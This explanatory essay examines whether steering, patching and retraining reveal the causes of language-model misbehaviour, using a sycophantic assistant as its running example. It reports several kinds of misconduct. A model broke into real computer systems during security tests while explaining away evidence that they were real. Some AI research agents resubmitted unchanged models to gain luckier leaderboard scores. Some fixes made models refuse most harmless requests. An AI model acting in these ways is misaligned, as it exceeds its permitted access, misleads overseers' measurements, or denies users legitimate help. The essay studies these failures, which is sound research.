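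Two comparison models failed the test: the original Qwen model and a model trained on the same moves but only on final answers. In both, a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly from the edited token, because the token itself spells out the bit. But changing the bit internally left their next answers at chance, so the models did not use this information as a state.

The successful edit was a difference between averages, like the company's steering vector. It stood out because a later computation used the changed value according to its meaning. An investigator could look for the same thing in the flattering assistant. Suppose the prompt includes a calendar with a meeting on Wednesday, but the user says the meeting is on Thursday and asks what day comes two days after it. The model should answer Saturday if steering makes it accept the user's claim, but if steering merely adds compliments,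 it will praise the user and answer Friday.

### Steering with very large vectors

Shih and colleagues next steered the model trained on the quaternion rules with a function vector, a widely used kind of steering vector that averages the outputs of a few attention heads. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the register edit. But it changed the activations by 2.2 times as much, and at most 13% of its energy (its squared length) lay in the register's 16 directions. The answers alone would not have revealed this difference. The researchers acknowledge that later layers could still have converted the vector into a change in the register, or that the model might have another register elsewhere.

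They then tested function vectors on ordinary language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to change verbs from the present to the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples and a new word. A shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong words, which hid the task. For 64 prompts per model, they ran the model on the shuffled version and tried several ways of restoring the correct answer.

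As a reference, they replaced the activations at the last token with those from the correct prompt, at one chosen layer and at every layer after it. This made both models choose the correct answer every time. The researchers measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one, as a share of the gain from the reference:

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
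|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector reduced to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Average natural change, enlarged to the size of the steering vector | 61% | 9% |
| Steering vector for a different task, same size | 67% | −3% |
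| Random vector, same size | 18% | −32% |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the shuffled prompt and on the correct one. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They worked at that size but did almost nothing at the natural size. Giving the model its exact activations from the correct prompt at that one layer also did almost nothing. The successful steering therefore cannot have worked by recreating the model's natural state at that point.

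In Llama the vector's direction mattered as well as its size, because no other vector of equal length came close to 82%. In Qwen a vector made for a different task did about as well as the past-tense vector, and both figures are too uncertain for the difference between them to mean much. An investigator who had tried only the past-tense vector could reasonably have believed that it represented the past tense. The average natural change in the table is a contrastive vector like the company's. It restored most of the effect in Qwen but little in Llama.

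Two further experiments failed to find a more natural explanation. In the first, the researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. In the second experiment, they changed which of two labels stood for the correct answer. The unsteered models mostly followed the new labels (93% of pairs in Qwen and 70% in Llama), but the effect of steering did not switch with them, so the vector wasn't a general signal for the correct answer.

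The evidence covers one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The one-layer replacement also changed only the last token, so later attention heads could have brought back misleading information from the shuffled examples in the earlier tokens. The model may also represent the task at several layers or tokens at once. The study therefore shows that strong steering can work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, but not that steering usually does. If the company found that subtracting its vector reduced flattery from 40% to 4%, it would learn that later layers respond to the vector. It still wouldn't know whether the model's own flattery depends on anything like that vector, especially if the vector were dozens of times larger than the usual difference between flattering and honest replies.

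Some steering experiments stay much closer to the model's usual activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) steered, patched and added noise to activations in Google's Gemma 3 to study how it reports its confidence. The altered activations had between 91% and 110% of their original length and a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, so they changed about as much as activations differ between prompts. Comparable changes at the next token affected the reported confidence markedly differently, which is evidence against a general disruption of the model. However, cosine similarity is a lenient measure here, because even unrelated prompts usually gave similarities of 0.997 or more at that position. Altered activations could therefore score above 0.99 and still be an unusual combination.

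### Following the natural shape of the activations

If the trouble comes from leaving the natural range, researchers could try to steer within it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 activations separately for each correct answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. This curve is a manifold, a shape that can bend through a space with many more dimensions than its own.

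A straight line between two points on a loop cuts across the middle, where no natural activations lie. If the loop were a perfect circle, the halfway point between Monday and Thursday would be 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves. The researchers replaced the model's activations with a series of points running from one day to another, first along the straight line and then along the curve. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more probable than any day.

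Each path's score was how far the model's answers strayed from the probabilities it gives without intervention. Manifold steering scored 0.34 for weekdays against 0.93 for the straight line, and 0.36 against 1.09 for months. It also did better on letters and ages, and on average its score was 2.8 times lower. A search for activations that would produce natural answers found a path closer to the curve than to the straight line. In another task, the model learned a grid of words from its prompt. Steering along one side of the fitted surface changed the position in that direction while hardly affecting the other, a specificity that ordinary steering often lacks.

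These results support the idea that some side effects come from the shape of the path. But both methods start and end at the same averages, so the comparison covers only the points between them, not vectors 26 or 77 times the natural size. Weekdays and ages also have a known order, which makes it easy to fit a curve, while flattery has no obvious order. Natural activations can also have no effect. In Shih's experiment on the same Llama model, they did nothing at layer 8, whereas Wurgaft's team changed the answers by replacing activations at layer 28. By then the model may already have computed the answer, in which case the replacement edits the result more than the reasoning behind it.

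### Steering as causal evidence

Jørgensen and Hansen defend steering as evidence. They argue that labels should also pass a causal test, because a feature can seem to mean different things in different collections of texts. If strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, this confirms the label.

They took features from sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and labelled them with the tags that users had attached to posts on the question site Stack Exchange. To steer, they set the chosen feature's strength to a fixed value. The feature's own strength no longer depends on the prompt, but the rest of the activations do. If s is the current strength, c the new one and d the feature's direction, the activations change from h to

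h + (c − s)d

The vector therefore contains a single direction, without the correlated features that a contrast between prompts would add. Overlaps remain, because later layers receive only the sum. Steering with features chosen and labelled this way came close to LoRA on AxBench, but not to prompting. The method kept only features that also did well on a measure of their influence on the output, so the result doesn't show that an accurately labelled feature will usually steer the model. However, the researchers report that the interpretability-based parts of the method alone selected features that were "surprisingly causal of their identified labels".

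Running the same prompts with and without steering shows that the feature's direction affects what the model writes, because only the intervention can explain the difference. This doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering it. Steering gave similarly good evidence that Qwen's past-tense vector affected its answers, but a vector for another task did just as well.

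## Does a successful fix confirm the diagnosed mechanism?

Investigators who repair a model and then name the cause of its misbehaviour are relying on an argument, though they rarely write it out. For a suspected mechanism M, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The fix changed M.
2. The misbehaviour then stopped.
3. The fix could have stopped the misbehaviour only by changing M.
4. Therefore M caused the misbehaviour.

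M may be part of the network, such as the "agree with the user" feature, or part of the training process, such as a reward.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is easy to establish when M belongs to the training process. OpenAI could be certain that its goblin reward was gone because it had removed it. If M is inside the network, investigators have to measure it before and after the fix. The investigators of the flattering assistant instead measured the flattery and assumed that the feature had weakened too.

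A fix can also change M in one sense but not in another. The preference training that Lee and colleagues studied barely altered the weights of GPT-2's toxic neurons but made those neurons less active, so whether it changed M depends on whether M is the weights or the activity. Retraining might also move a computation to a slightly different direction in the activations. A measurement along the old direction would then fall even though the model still performed the computation.

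Whether premise 2 holds depends on the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. One experiment targeted prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The agents were scored on a single test, on which their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. On two other prompt injection tests, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse.

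Scores also vary by chance. Some of the agents resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier result, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Premise 3, the exclusion condition, requires every path from the fix to the misbehaviour to run through M. The argument depends mostly on this premise. Investigators can measure M and the misbehaviour directly, but premise 3 concerns everything else the fix changed, and retraining, fine-tuning and steering usually change much more than M.

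Chen's team had to guard against several of these other paths. A model that refuses more requests gives fewer harmful answers, whatever caused those answers. When agents tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, the researchers rejected any method that also made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on one test and 95.2% on another, while the accepted ones closed 28.6% and 43.1%. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

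In experiments on larger models, the researchers also checked for nonsense, which would pass a judge looking for harmful content, and for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. These checks cover only the paths the researchers thought of, so a fix could still work by one that nobody has considered.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may be too strong. Taking aspirin relieves a headache only by raising the level of aspirin in the blood. If M is that level, all three premises hold, but a lack of aspirin didn't cause the headache. The premises show that changing M can stop the misbehaviour. To show that M produced it, investigators also need evidence that M was operating when the model misbehaved. If the company had cured its assistant's flattery only by adding a fact-checking habit, the cure wouldn't show that a lack of the habit had caused the flattery.

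### What a success is worth

Investigators are seldom certain of premise 3, so it helps to put the argument in probabilities. Let P(M) be the probability, before anyone tries the fix, that M is the cause. After the fix works, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P(M | works) = P(works | M) × P(M) / [P(works | M) × P(M) + P(works | not M) × P(not M)]

Suppose the diagnosed mechanism, M, has a 0.5 probability of being the cause, and the fix has a 0.9 chance of working if it is. If the fix also has a 0.8 chance of working when something else is the cause, success raises the probability that M is the cause only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 0.53, so the investigators have learned almost nothing. If the fix had only a 0.1 chance of working when something else is the cause, success would raise that probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90.

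| Chance that the fix works if M is not the cause | Probability of M after a success | Probability of M after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

In the bottom row, premise 3 holds. The fix can work only through M, so a success proves that M matters, however doubtful M was beforehand. The further a case is from that row, the less investigators learn from a success. Making the fix more reliable hardly helps. Even if it were certain to work when M is the cause, a success in the top row would raise the probability that M is the cause only to 0.56.

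Retraining against the misbehaviour itself probably belongs near the top of the table. Training the assistant on corrected replies would tend to reduce flattery whether it came from the agreement feature, a habit of copying the user's wording or something nobody had thought of. That makes the fix useful to a developer, but its success is poor evidence about the cause.

The table also shows that when a fix nearly always works, a failure is more informative than a success. In the top row, a failure lowers the probability of M from 0.50 to 0.33, while a success raises it only to 0.53. The calculation assumes that the fix would work nine times out of ten if M were the cause, an assumption that is often false for language models.

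### Fixes that work in the wrong place

Some of the earliest evidence on how often a fix works without a correct diagnosis came from attempts to edit facts in a language model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion weights, could state correctly, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where the model stored a fact. They added random noise to the numbers representing the subject, "The Space Needle", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The layers that restored the most seemed to hold the fact.

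To change a fact, they used ROME, which slightly alters the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Causal tracing did not predict where edits would succeed, even though developers of editing methods had relied on it to decide which layers to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally operates, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The pattern also held for other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and for other models.

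Editing worked at almost every layer, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Suppose an investigator traces the Seattle fact to layer 17, edits that layer and succeeds. If we take 99% as the rough chance of success when layer 17 holds the fact and 96% as the rough chance when it doesn't, the success raises the probability that layer 17 holds the fact from 0.50 to 0.51.

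This doesn't show that causal tracing was wrong about where the facts were stored. Giving a model a new answer is a different task from removing the old one, and an edit in one layer might override what another layer supplies. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing task, including erasing a fact. In the variant most like tracing, the model received the noisy prompt and the edit had to restore the true answer. Tracing results predicted success in that variant to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

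*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later tested the inference under more favourable conditions. It began by repeating an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from false ones, picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a steering vector to each. This made the model's answers more truthful. When they steered 16 random heads instead, in a test repeated 16 times, there was often no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have accepted this as proof that the 16 selected heads were special.

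Wang and Veitch suspected that the steering vectors might have been worse at the random heads, because a vector built from differences between averages is likely to be noisy if the head carries little information about truthfulness. They therefore replaced the vectors with the best edits they could find. To do this, they trained a form of LoRA that could add to the model's activations only through the chosen heads, using pairs of truthful and false answers. At the 16 probed heads, this worked about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. It often worked just as well at the same 16 random heads where steering had failed.

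They then restricted the edit to one head at a time. Of 24 heads picked at random, five did as well as the unrestricted training, and the probes had not singled out any of the five. An investigator who had tried only one of these five could have concluded that it was the cause because the fix had changed it, and someone else could have concluded the same about any of the other four.

This is probably because every attention head adds its output to the same running list of numbers, so an edit at almost any head can push that list in a direction that later layers respond to. The edits were also not entirely local. Each one wrote only through the chosen heads, but its strength on a given input depended on the outputs of every head in the layer. The probed heads kept a slight advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the answers the model wrote. The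 experiment covers only one model and one set of questions, so we can't infer from it how often a random head would work elsewhere.

### Fixes found by search

Chen's automated researchers work more like a company repairing an assistant. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score on three to five tests and tried again. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one test. Anthropic's summary reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap across the ten kinds of misbehaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that also fine-tunes models to reduce sycophancy and other failures with little human help.

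Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining why the misbehaviour arises and why its method should help. The researchers froze the paper before anyone saw the results, so that the agent could not invent an explanation afterwards. But methods survived on their scores alone, so one with a mistaken explanation would also have survived if it scored highly.

The winning method for deception shows that a fix can work without doing much to confirm the diagnosis behind it. Its paper proposes that Google's Gemma-2-2B knows the truth but reports something else when the prompt puts it under pressure. This may well be right. A human researcher's proposal in the same study gives the same explanation and cites an experiment in which copying activations from a prompt without pressure made Gemma resist the pressure 86% of the time, up from 49%. That experiment is evidence for the diagnosis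 because it changed the state proposed as the cause. The training method's success adds little evidence, because training a model to give true answers could make it more truthful under many different diagnoses.

The agents mostly chose methods that other researchers had already found to work. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which doesn't require any view about what inside the model produces the flattery. About a quarter of all 1,601 proposals also used steering, which assumes that the behaviour has a direction in the activations, but the score was for the complete recipe, not the steering alone.

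Searching through many fixes also makes a success less informative. Chen and colleagues compared roughly 150 scored methods for each kind of misbehaviour, and warn that the best score is too high because it is the maximum of many noisy ones. Suppose a fix based on a wrong diagnosis has a 2% chance of working. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 150 would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The attempts in the study weren't independent, since the agents read and copied one another's work, but a human team faces the same problem if it tries one fix after another until something works, then reports the last fix along with the theory behind it. Its result belongs in the top row of the table or worse.

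### When the fix fails

A failed fix often doesn't rule out a diagnosis either, because networks can compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened while the model was processing the text, without any further training. It also happened in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Later work on the phenomenon includes *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

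McGrath and colleagues also found that feed-forward blocks in the late layers tend to lower the score of whatever word the model favours most. An invented example shows how both effects hide the contribution of an ablated part. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the next word, other parts add 2, and a late block then subtracts half of the total. The final score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If a researcher switches the head off, the other parts still add 2, the late block subtracts 1 and the final score is 1. If a backup head also becomes active and adds 2.5, the total before the subtraction is 4.5 and the final score is 2.25. The score has then fallen by only 0.25, although the head supplied 3 of the original 5.

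The ablation in this example is surgical. The backup head becomes active because the first head was removed, so the path from the ablation to the score still runs through the target. The researcher has correctly measured what happens when the first head is missing, but would be wrong to conclude that it did nothing before the ablation.

Backup mechanisms lower the chance that a fix works when the diagnosis is right, so a failed fix is weaker evidence against the diagnosis. Suppose M has a 0.50 probability of being the cause, and an investigator ablates it so precisely that the fix has only a 0.1 chance of working if M is not the cause. If the fix has a 0.9 chance of working when M is the cause, a failure reduces the probability of M to 0.10. If backups lower that 0.9 to 0.3, a failure reduces the probability only to 0.44.

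A fix can also fail because the method is too weak. In one experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted agents to ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, which the agents could construct however they liked. Their best method closed only 4.5% of the safety gap. The best method from agents that could also add a loss term comparing the model's outputs with those of a frozen copy closed 18.7%, and the best from unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. A team that blamed sycophancy on a lack of suitable examples and supplied them through ordinary fine-tuning might have seen little improvement and dropped the diagnosis too soon.

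A failed fix still supports a narrower conclusion. If the misbehaviour continues after investigators have confirmed that M is off, something else in the network can produce it without M. A repair has to address that other cause too. To find out whether it was already active before the fix, the investigators can check which other parts of the network changed their output when M was turned off.

### What retraining shows about the data

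Retraining is a much better experiment for testing whether the training data caused the behaviour. Suppose the company trains two copies of its assistant from the same starting weights, with the same algorithm, learning rate, number of steps and random seed, and changes only the data. If one copy flatters users and the other doesn't, the change of data made the difference. The retraining alters a huge number of weights and activations, but all of those changes lie on the causal path from the data to the behaviour, which the exclusion condition allows. The same retraining can therefore be a surgical test of the data even if it is a fat-handed test of the agreement feature.

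One pair of runs shows the effect for one seed. Another seed might give a larger or smaller difference, so a general claim about the data's effect needs several pairs. Using the same seed for both runs also controls for less if the two datasets differ in size, because the model then receives its examples in a different order.

It is harder to say which feature of the data mattered. The company's corrected dialogues all contain a correction, but they are also polite, all concern users who are wrong, and may be longer or more formal than the assistant's usual replies. If an investigator credits the corrections, these other features are off-target variables. She could test her claim with a second dataset that has the same politeness, length and subjects but no corrections.

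More than half of the methods that Chen's agents proposed use matched pairs, which are examples that differ in only one respect. The winning method for deception used pairs of identically worded prompts, with a planted statement that was true in one and false in the other. It trained the model to continue from the true statement and to correct the false one. But these pairs were one of six kinds of example in the training set, so the method's success doesn't show that the pairs caused it.

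Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar comparison in 2026 while investigating four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly explained away evidence that the systems were real. The company calls this biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause for it in the model's training. But it had two versions of the model that had continued from the same checkpoint partway through reinforcement learning. One received more "alignment environments", training tasks such as an impossible assignment that rewards the model only for accepting failure.

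The company tested the released Mythos 5 and a version trained with more alignment environments on 12 simulated scenarios, running each scenario five times and scoring the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The mean score was about 4.1 for the released model and about 2.8 for the other version, compared with about 5.2 for the checkpoint both were trained from. Because the two versions started from the same weights, this is reasonable evidence that the difference in training changed the behaviour.

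The comparison is weaker evidence that the alignment environments caused the gap. It involves one training run for each version, and repeating the scenarios doesn't show how much the result would vary if the company repeated the training. Of the two versions that the company considered releasing, the one without the environments also had a new reward that discouraged unnecessary clarifying questions. If the comparison used those two versions, the new reward could account for some of the gap.

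The comparison also can't show why Mythos 5 reasoned this way. Anthropic suggests that models may lean toward believing they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulated environments. Rewarding a model for stopping at an obstacle might reduce biased reasoning whether or not that explanation is correct.

### Whether the mechanism matters if the fix works

A developer could reply that control is enough, because once the assistant has stopped flattering people, it makes no practical difference which feature was responsible. The automated researchers provide good evidence for this position, since they got their results without anyone having to confirm a mechanism. Their methods improved results on a test they had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly every case, the methods also reduced misbehaviour in conversations where another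 model tried to provoke it. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on them closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model.

But a developer who claims to have the misbehaviour under control is making a prediction about untested situations. The methods that agents developed against a single test mostly failed on other tests. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, which can undo a repair that only bypasses the old mechanism.

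Others could argue that such predictions require knowledge of the mechanism. Two repairs may score equally well on a test but behave differently elsewhere. The two-weight model, for example, kept most of its fault on a prompt outside its training. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about deception. A model may lie because a user pressures it or because somebody has told it to lie, and a fix for one kind of lying need not work for the other. For each kind of misbehaviour, they therefore required the unseen test to involve the same mechanism as the tests the agents were working on. The good results on unseen tests show that a fix can carry over to new situations with the same mechanism, but not that it will carry over to a different mechanism. The researchers also needed some idea of the mechanism to choose the tests.

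Broad testing can substitute for some of this knowledge. Agents that had to satisfy several tests at once found methods that generalised, even though nobody knew what those methods changed inside the model. How well this works depends on how closely the tests resemble real use. A chatbot developer with thousands of recorded conversations is well placed to rely on tests. For a rare failure that nobody has yet seen, there are no tests, and knowledge of the mechanism may be the only basis for a prediction.

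A third position is that searching for the cause may be hopeless because a distributed behaviour has no single cause. Yang and colleagues traced the fall in GPT-2's toxicity to small shifts across all the neurons in its feed-forward blocks, and OpenAI believes that several harmless-looking changes together made GPT-4o flatter its users. In such cases, it makes more sense to ask how much each part contributed than which part caused the behaviour.

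Wang and Veitch's five heads are weaker evidence for this position than they may seem. They show that researchers can control truthfulness from several places, but not that several places produce it. Similarly, a driver can stop a car by braking or by switching off the engine, even though only the engine was moving it.

Some behaviours seem to depend on a few parts of a network. In Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, sycophancy seemed to depend on eight attention heads, but those heads mattered much less when the models answered in their own words. Whether there is a single cause to find may therefore depend on the question format as well as the model.

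## What a surgical intervention on a network would require

To find out whether the "agree with the user" feature caused the flattery, the investigators would have to change that feature and nothing else that affects the reply, except through the feature. For a network, this means meeting four requirements:

1. They have a stated set of variables and a rule for computing each one from the activations.
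2. They can give the target variable a value of their choice.
3. They can check that any other variable that changed did so only because the target changed.
4. The altered activations are ones the model could produce on a real prompt.

Woodward's definition doesn't require natural activations, but the investigators need them because they want to explain what the assistant ordinarily does. An unusual state can activate parts of the network that are inactive on real prompts.

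Some requirements for a surgical intervention are easier to meet in a network than elsewhere. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and change every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. A model also computes its layers in order, so an edit at layer 10 can't change anything in layers 1 to 9 on the same text. The hard part is listing the variables, because nobody knows which concepts a network uses or how to compute them from its activations. Horizontally surgical interventions, which Baumgartner and colleagues proposed for biology, also depend on such a list.

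### Copying an activation from another run

The simplest candidate is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces one component's output with that component's output from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

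Patching sets its target exactly, and the copied value is natural because the model computed it on a real prompt. The combination may still be new, since the model's other activations come from a different prompt. The target is also broad. The two landmarks differ in country and age as well as city, and the component's output may carry all of these differences. To show that it carries the city, a researcher needs prompts that differ in as little else as possible.

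She must also decide how much to copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying every token's activations at one layer from one prompt to another of the same length makes the model give exactly the answer it gives to the first prompt, because later layers receive nothing else that differs between the two. Such a patch is surgical if the target is the whole layer, but it works equally well at every layer, so its success can't show where the model computes anything. Smaller patches are more informative. In one of their examples, two film reviews differed in an adjective and a verb, and copying the activations for either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

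### When activations count as a concept

Patching a component can show that it matters, but not which concept it represents. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction gives exact conditions for saying that a concept is a variable in a network. It relates a low-level causal model, which is the network with its activations as variables, to a high-level one, which is a simple algorithm with concepts as variables. Researchers assign each concept a group of activations and a function that converts them into the concept's value. They may leave some activations unassigned.

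The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two agree under intervention. Changing a group of activations, running the network and converting the result must give the same answer as changing the matching concept and running the algorithm.

Suppose the investigators think that the assistant works out whether the user is attached to a claim and whether the claim is false, and that it flatters the user when both are true. They write three prompts:

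| Prompt | User attached to the claim | Claim false | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user insists on a false claim | Yes | Yes | Flattery |
| B: the user asks for a check of a false claim | No | Yes | Correction |
| C: the user insists on a true claim | Yes | No | Confirmation |

To test the activations they have assigned to attachment, they run prompt A with those activations copied from prompt B. In the algorithm this turns attachment off and leaves the claim false, so the assistant should correct the user. They then run prompt A with the same activations copied from prompt C. The user is attached to the claim in both A and C, so the assistant should go on flattering. If it stops, the activations must carry something besides attachment, perhaps whether the claim is false. Investigators could easily leave out this second swap, which checks for side effects, because they hope to see no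 change in behaviour.

Researchers summarise such tests as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues also had to deal with concepts that share activations. A hard or soft intervention replaces the whole rule for computing an activation, so it would disturb every concept that the activation helps represent. They therefore define a more general operation, the interventional, which modifies the existing rule. In practice, researchers rewrite the activations in new coordinates, change one coordinate and convert back.

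For example, suppose the agreement feature is the sum of two activations, which are 6 and 0 on the first prompt and both 1 on the second. Their sum and difference together determine both activations. To copy only the sum from the second prompt to the first, the investigators set it to 2, keep the difference at 6 and convert back, which gives activations of 4 and −2. Many pairs of activations add up to 2, but only this one keeps the difference at 6, so the manipulation is no longer ambiguous. It may still be unnatural, because no prompt could lead to 4 and −2 if the layer never produces negative activations.

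### Searching for the right coordinates

Researchers seldom know in advance which coordinates to use. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger's team developed, finds them by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure, which in its usual form has these steps:

1. Write down an algorithm, and choose a concept in it, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that the concept may occupy.
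2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, and assign the chosen number of coordinates to the concept.
3. Run the network on two prompts, replace the assigned coordinates from one run with those from the other, convert back and let the run continue.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm to find out what the answer should be.
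5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make that answer more likely, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat with many pairs of prompts.
6. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search has not used.

The search specifies its variables, sets them exactly, and leaves the layer's other coordinates unchanged. But it evaluates a direction only by the answers that follow a swap, so it can select a direction that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

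### Directions that work by a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network whose output equals its input x. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first unit carries x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit passes x to the output.

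Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies in activations from a run with the input 5, but only along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two units equally. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would also have given 5, but this patch does it by using the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which no real input activates. The matching output can therefore make the direction seem to carry x.

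The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John, repeats John's name as the person giving away some milk, and stops just before the recipient's name. The right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction carrying this signal, both in that block and in the running list of numbers to which every component adds its output. They then copied activations between prompts with the names in the opposite order and measured the percentage drop in the model's preference for the right name. A drop of 100% means the preference has gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

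| What they copied | In the feed-forward block | In the running list after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that can't affect the next step of the computation. GPT-2 small's feed-forward blocks have 3,072 neurons but pass on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect. If a direction carries the signal, removing its disconnected part should hardly change the result. Removing it made little difference in the running list but eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward block.

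Makelov and colleagues also show that copying activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small weight edit like ROME's. Such an edit can therefore also work by activating a normally dormant pathway, which may be why Hase and colleagues could change facts by editing layers where tracing had not located them.

The feed-forward result could also mean that the block contains two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because it would have to be true of nearly every feed-forward block between two components that exchange information. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that some cancelling must occur whenever copying part of a state has a larger effect than copying all of it. To a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying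 the whole state. In the tiny network, copying along the misleading direction changes the output by 4, copying the third unit changes it by 4, and copying along the remaining direction, (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), changes it by −4. These changes add up to 4, the same as the effect of copying all three units.

They also found that distributed alignment search tends to select such parts, because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards larger effects without limit. In a film review task with a small Qwen model, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire prompt did. Across fourteen models, changing the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt removed most of the excess. Inside the network, the usual objective produced larger effects than copying the whole state did at most of the places they tested. At some of these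 places, copying the whole state had no significant effect.

They recommend comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state. If the direction has the larger effect, it needs further checks, but the result doesn't prove that the direction is misleading. The direction that Makelov's team found in the running list also had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%, and it kept most of that effect without its disconnected part.

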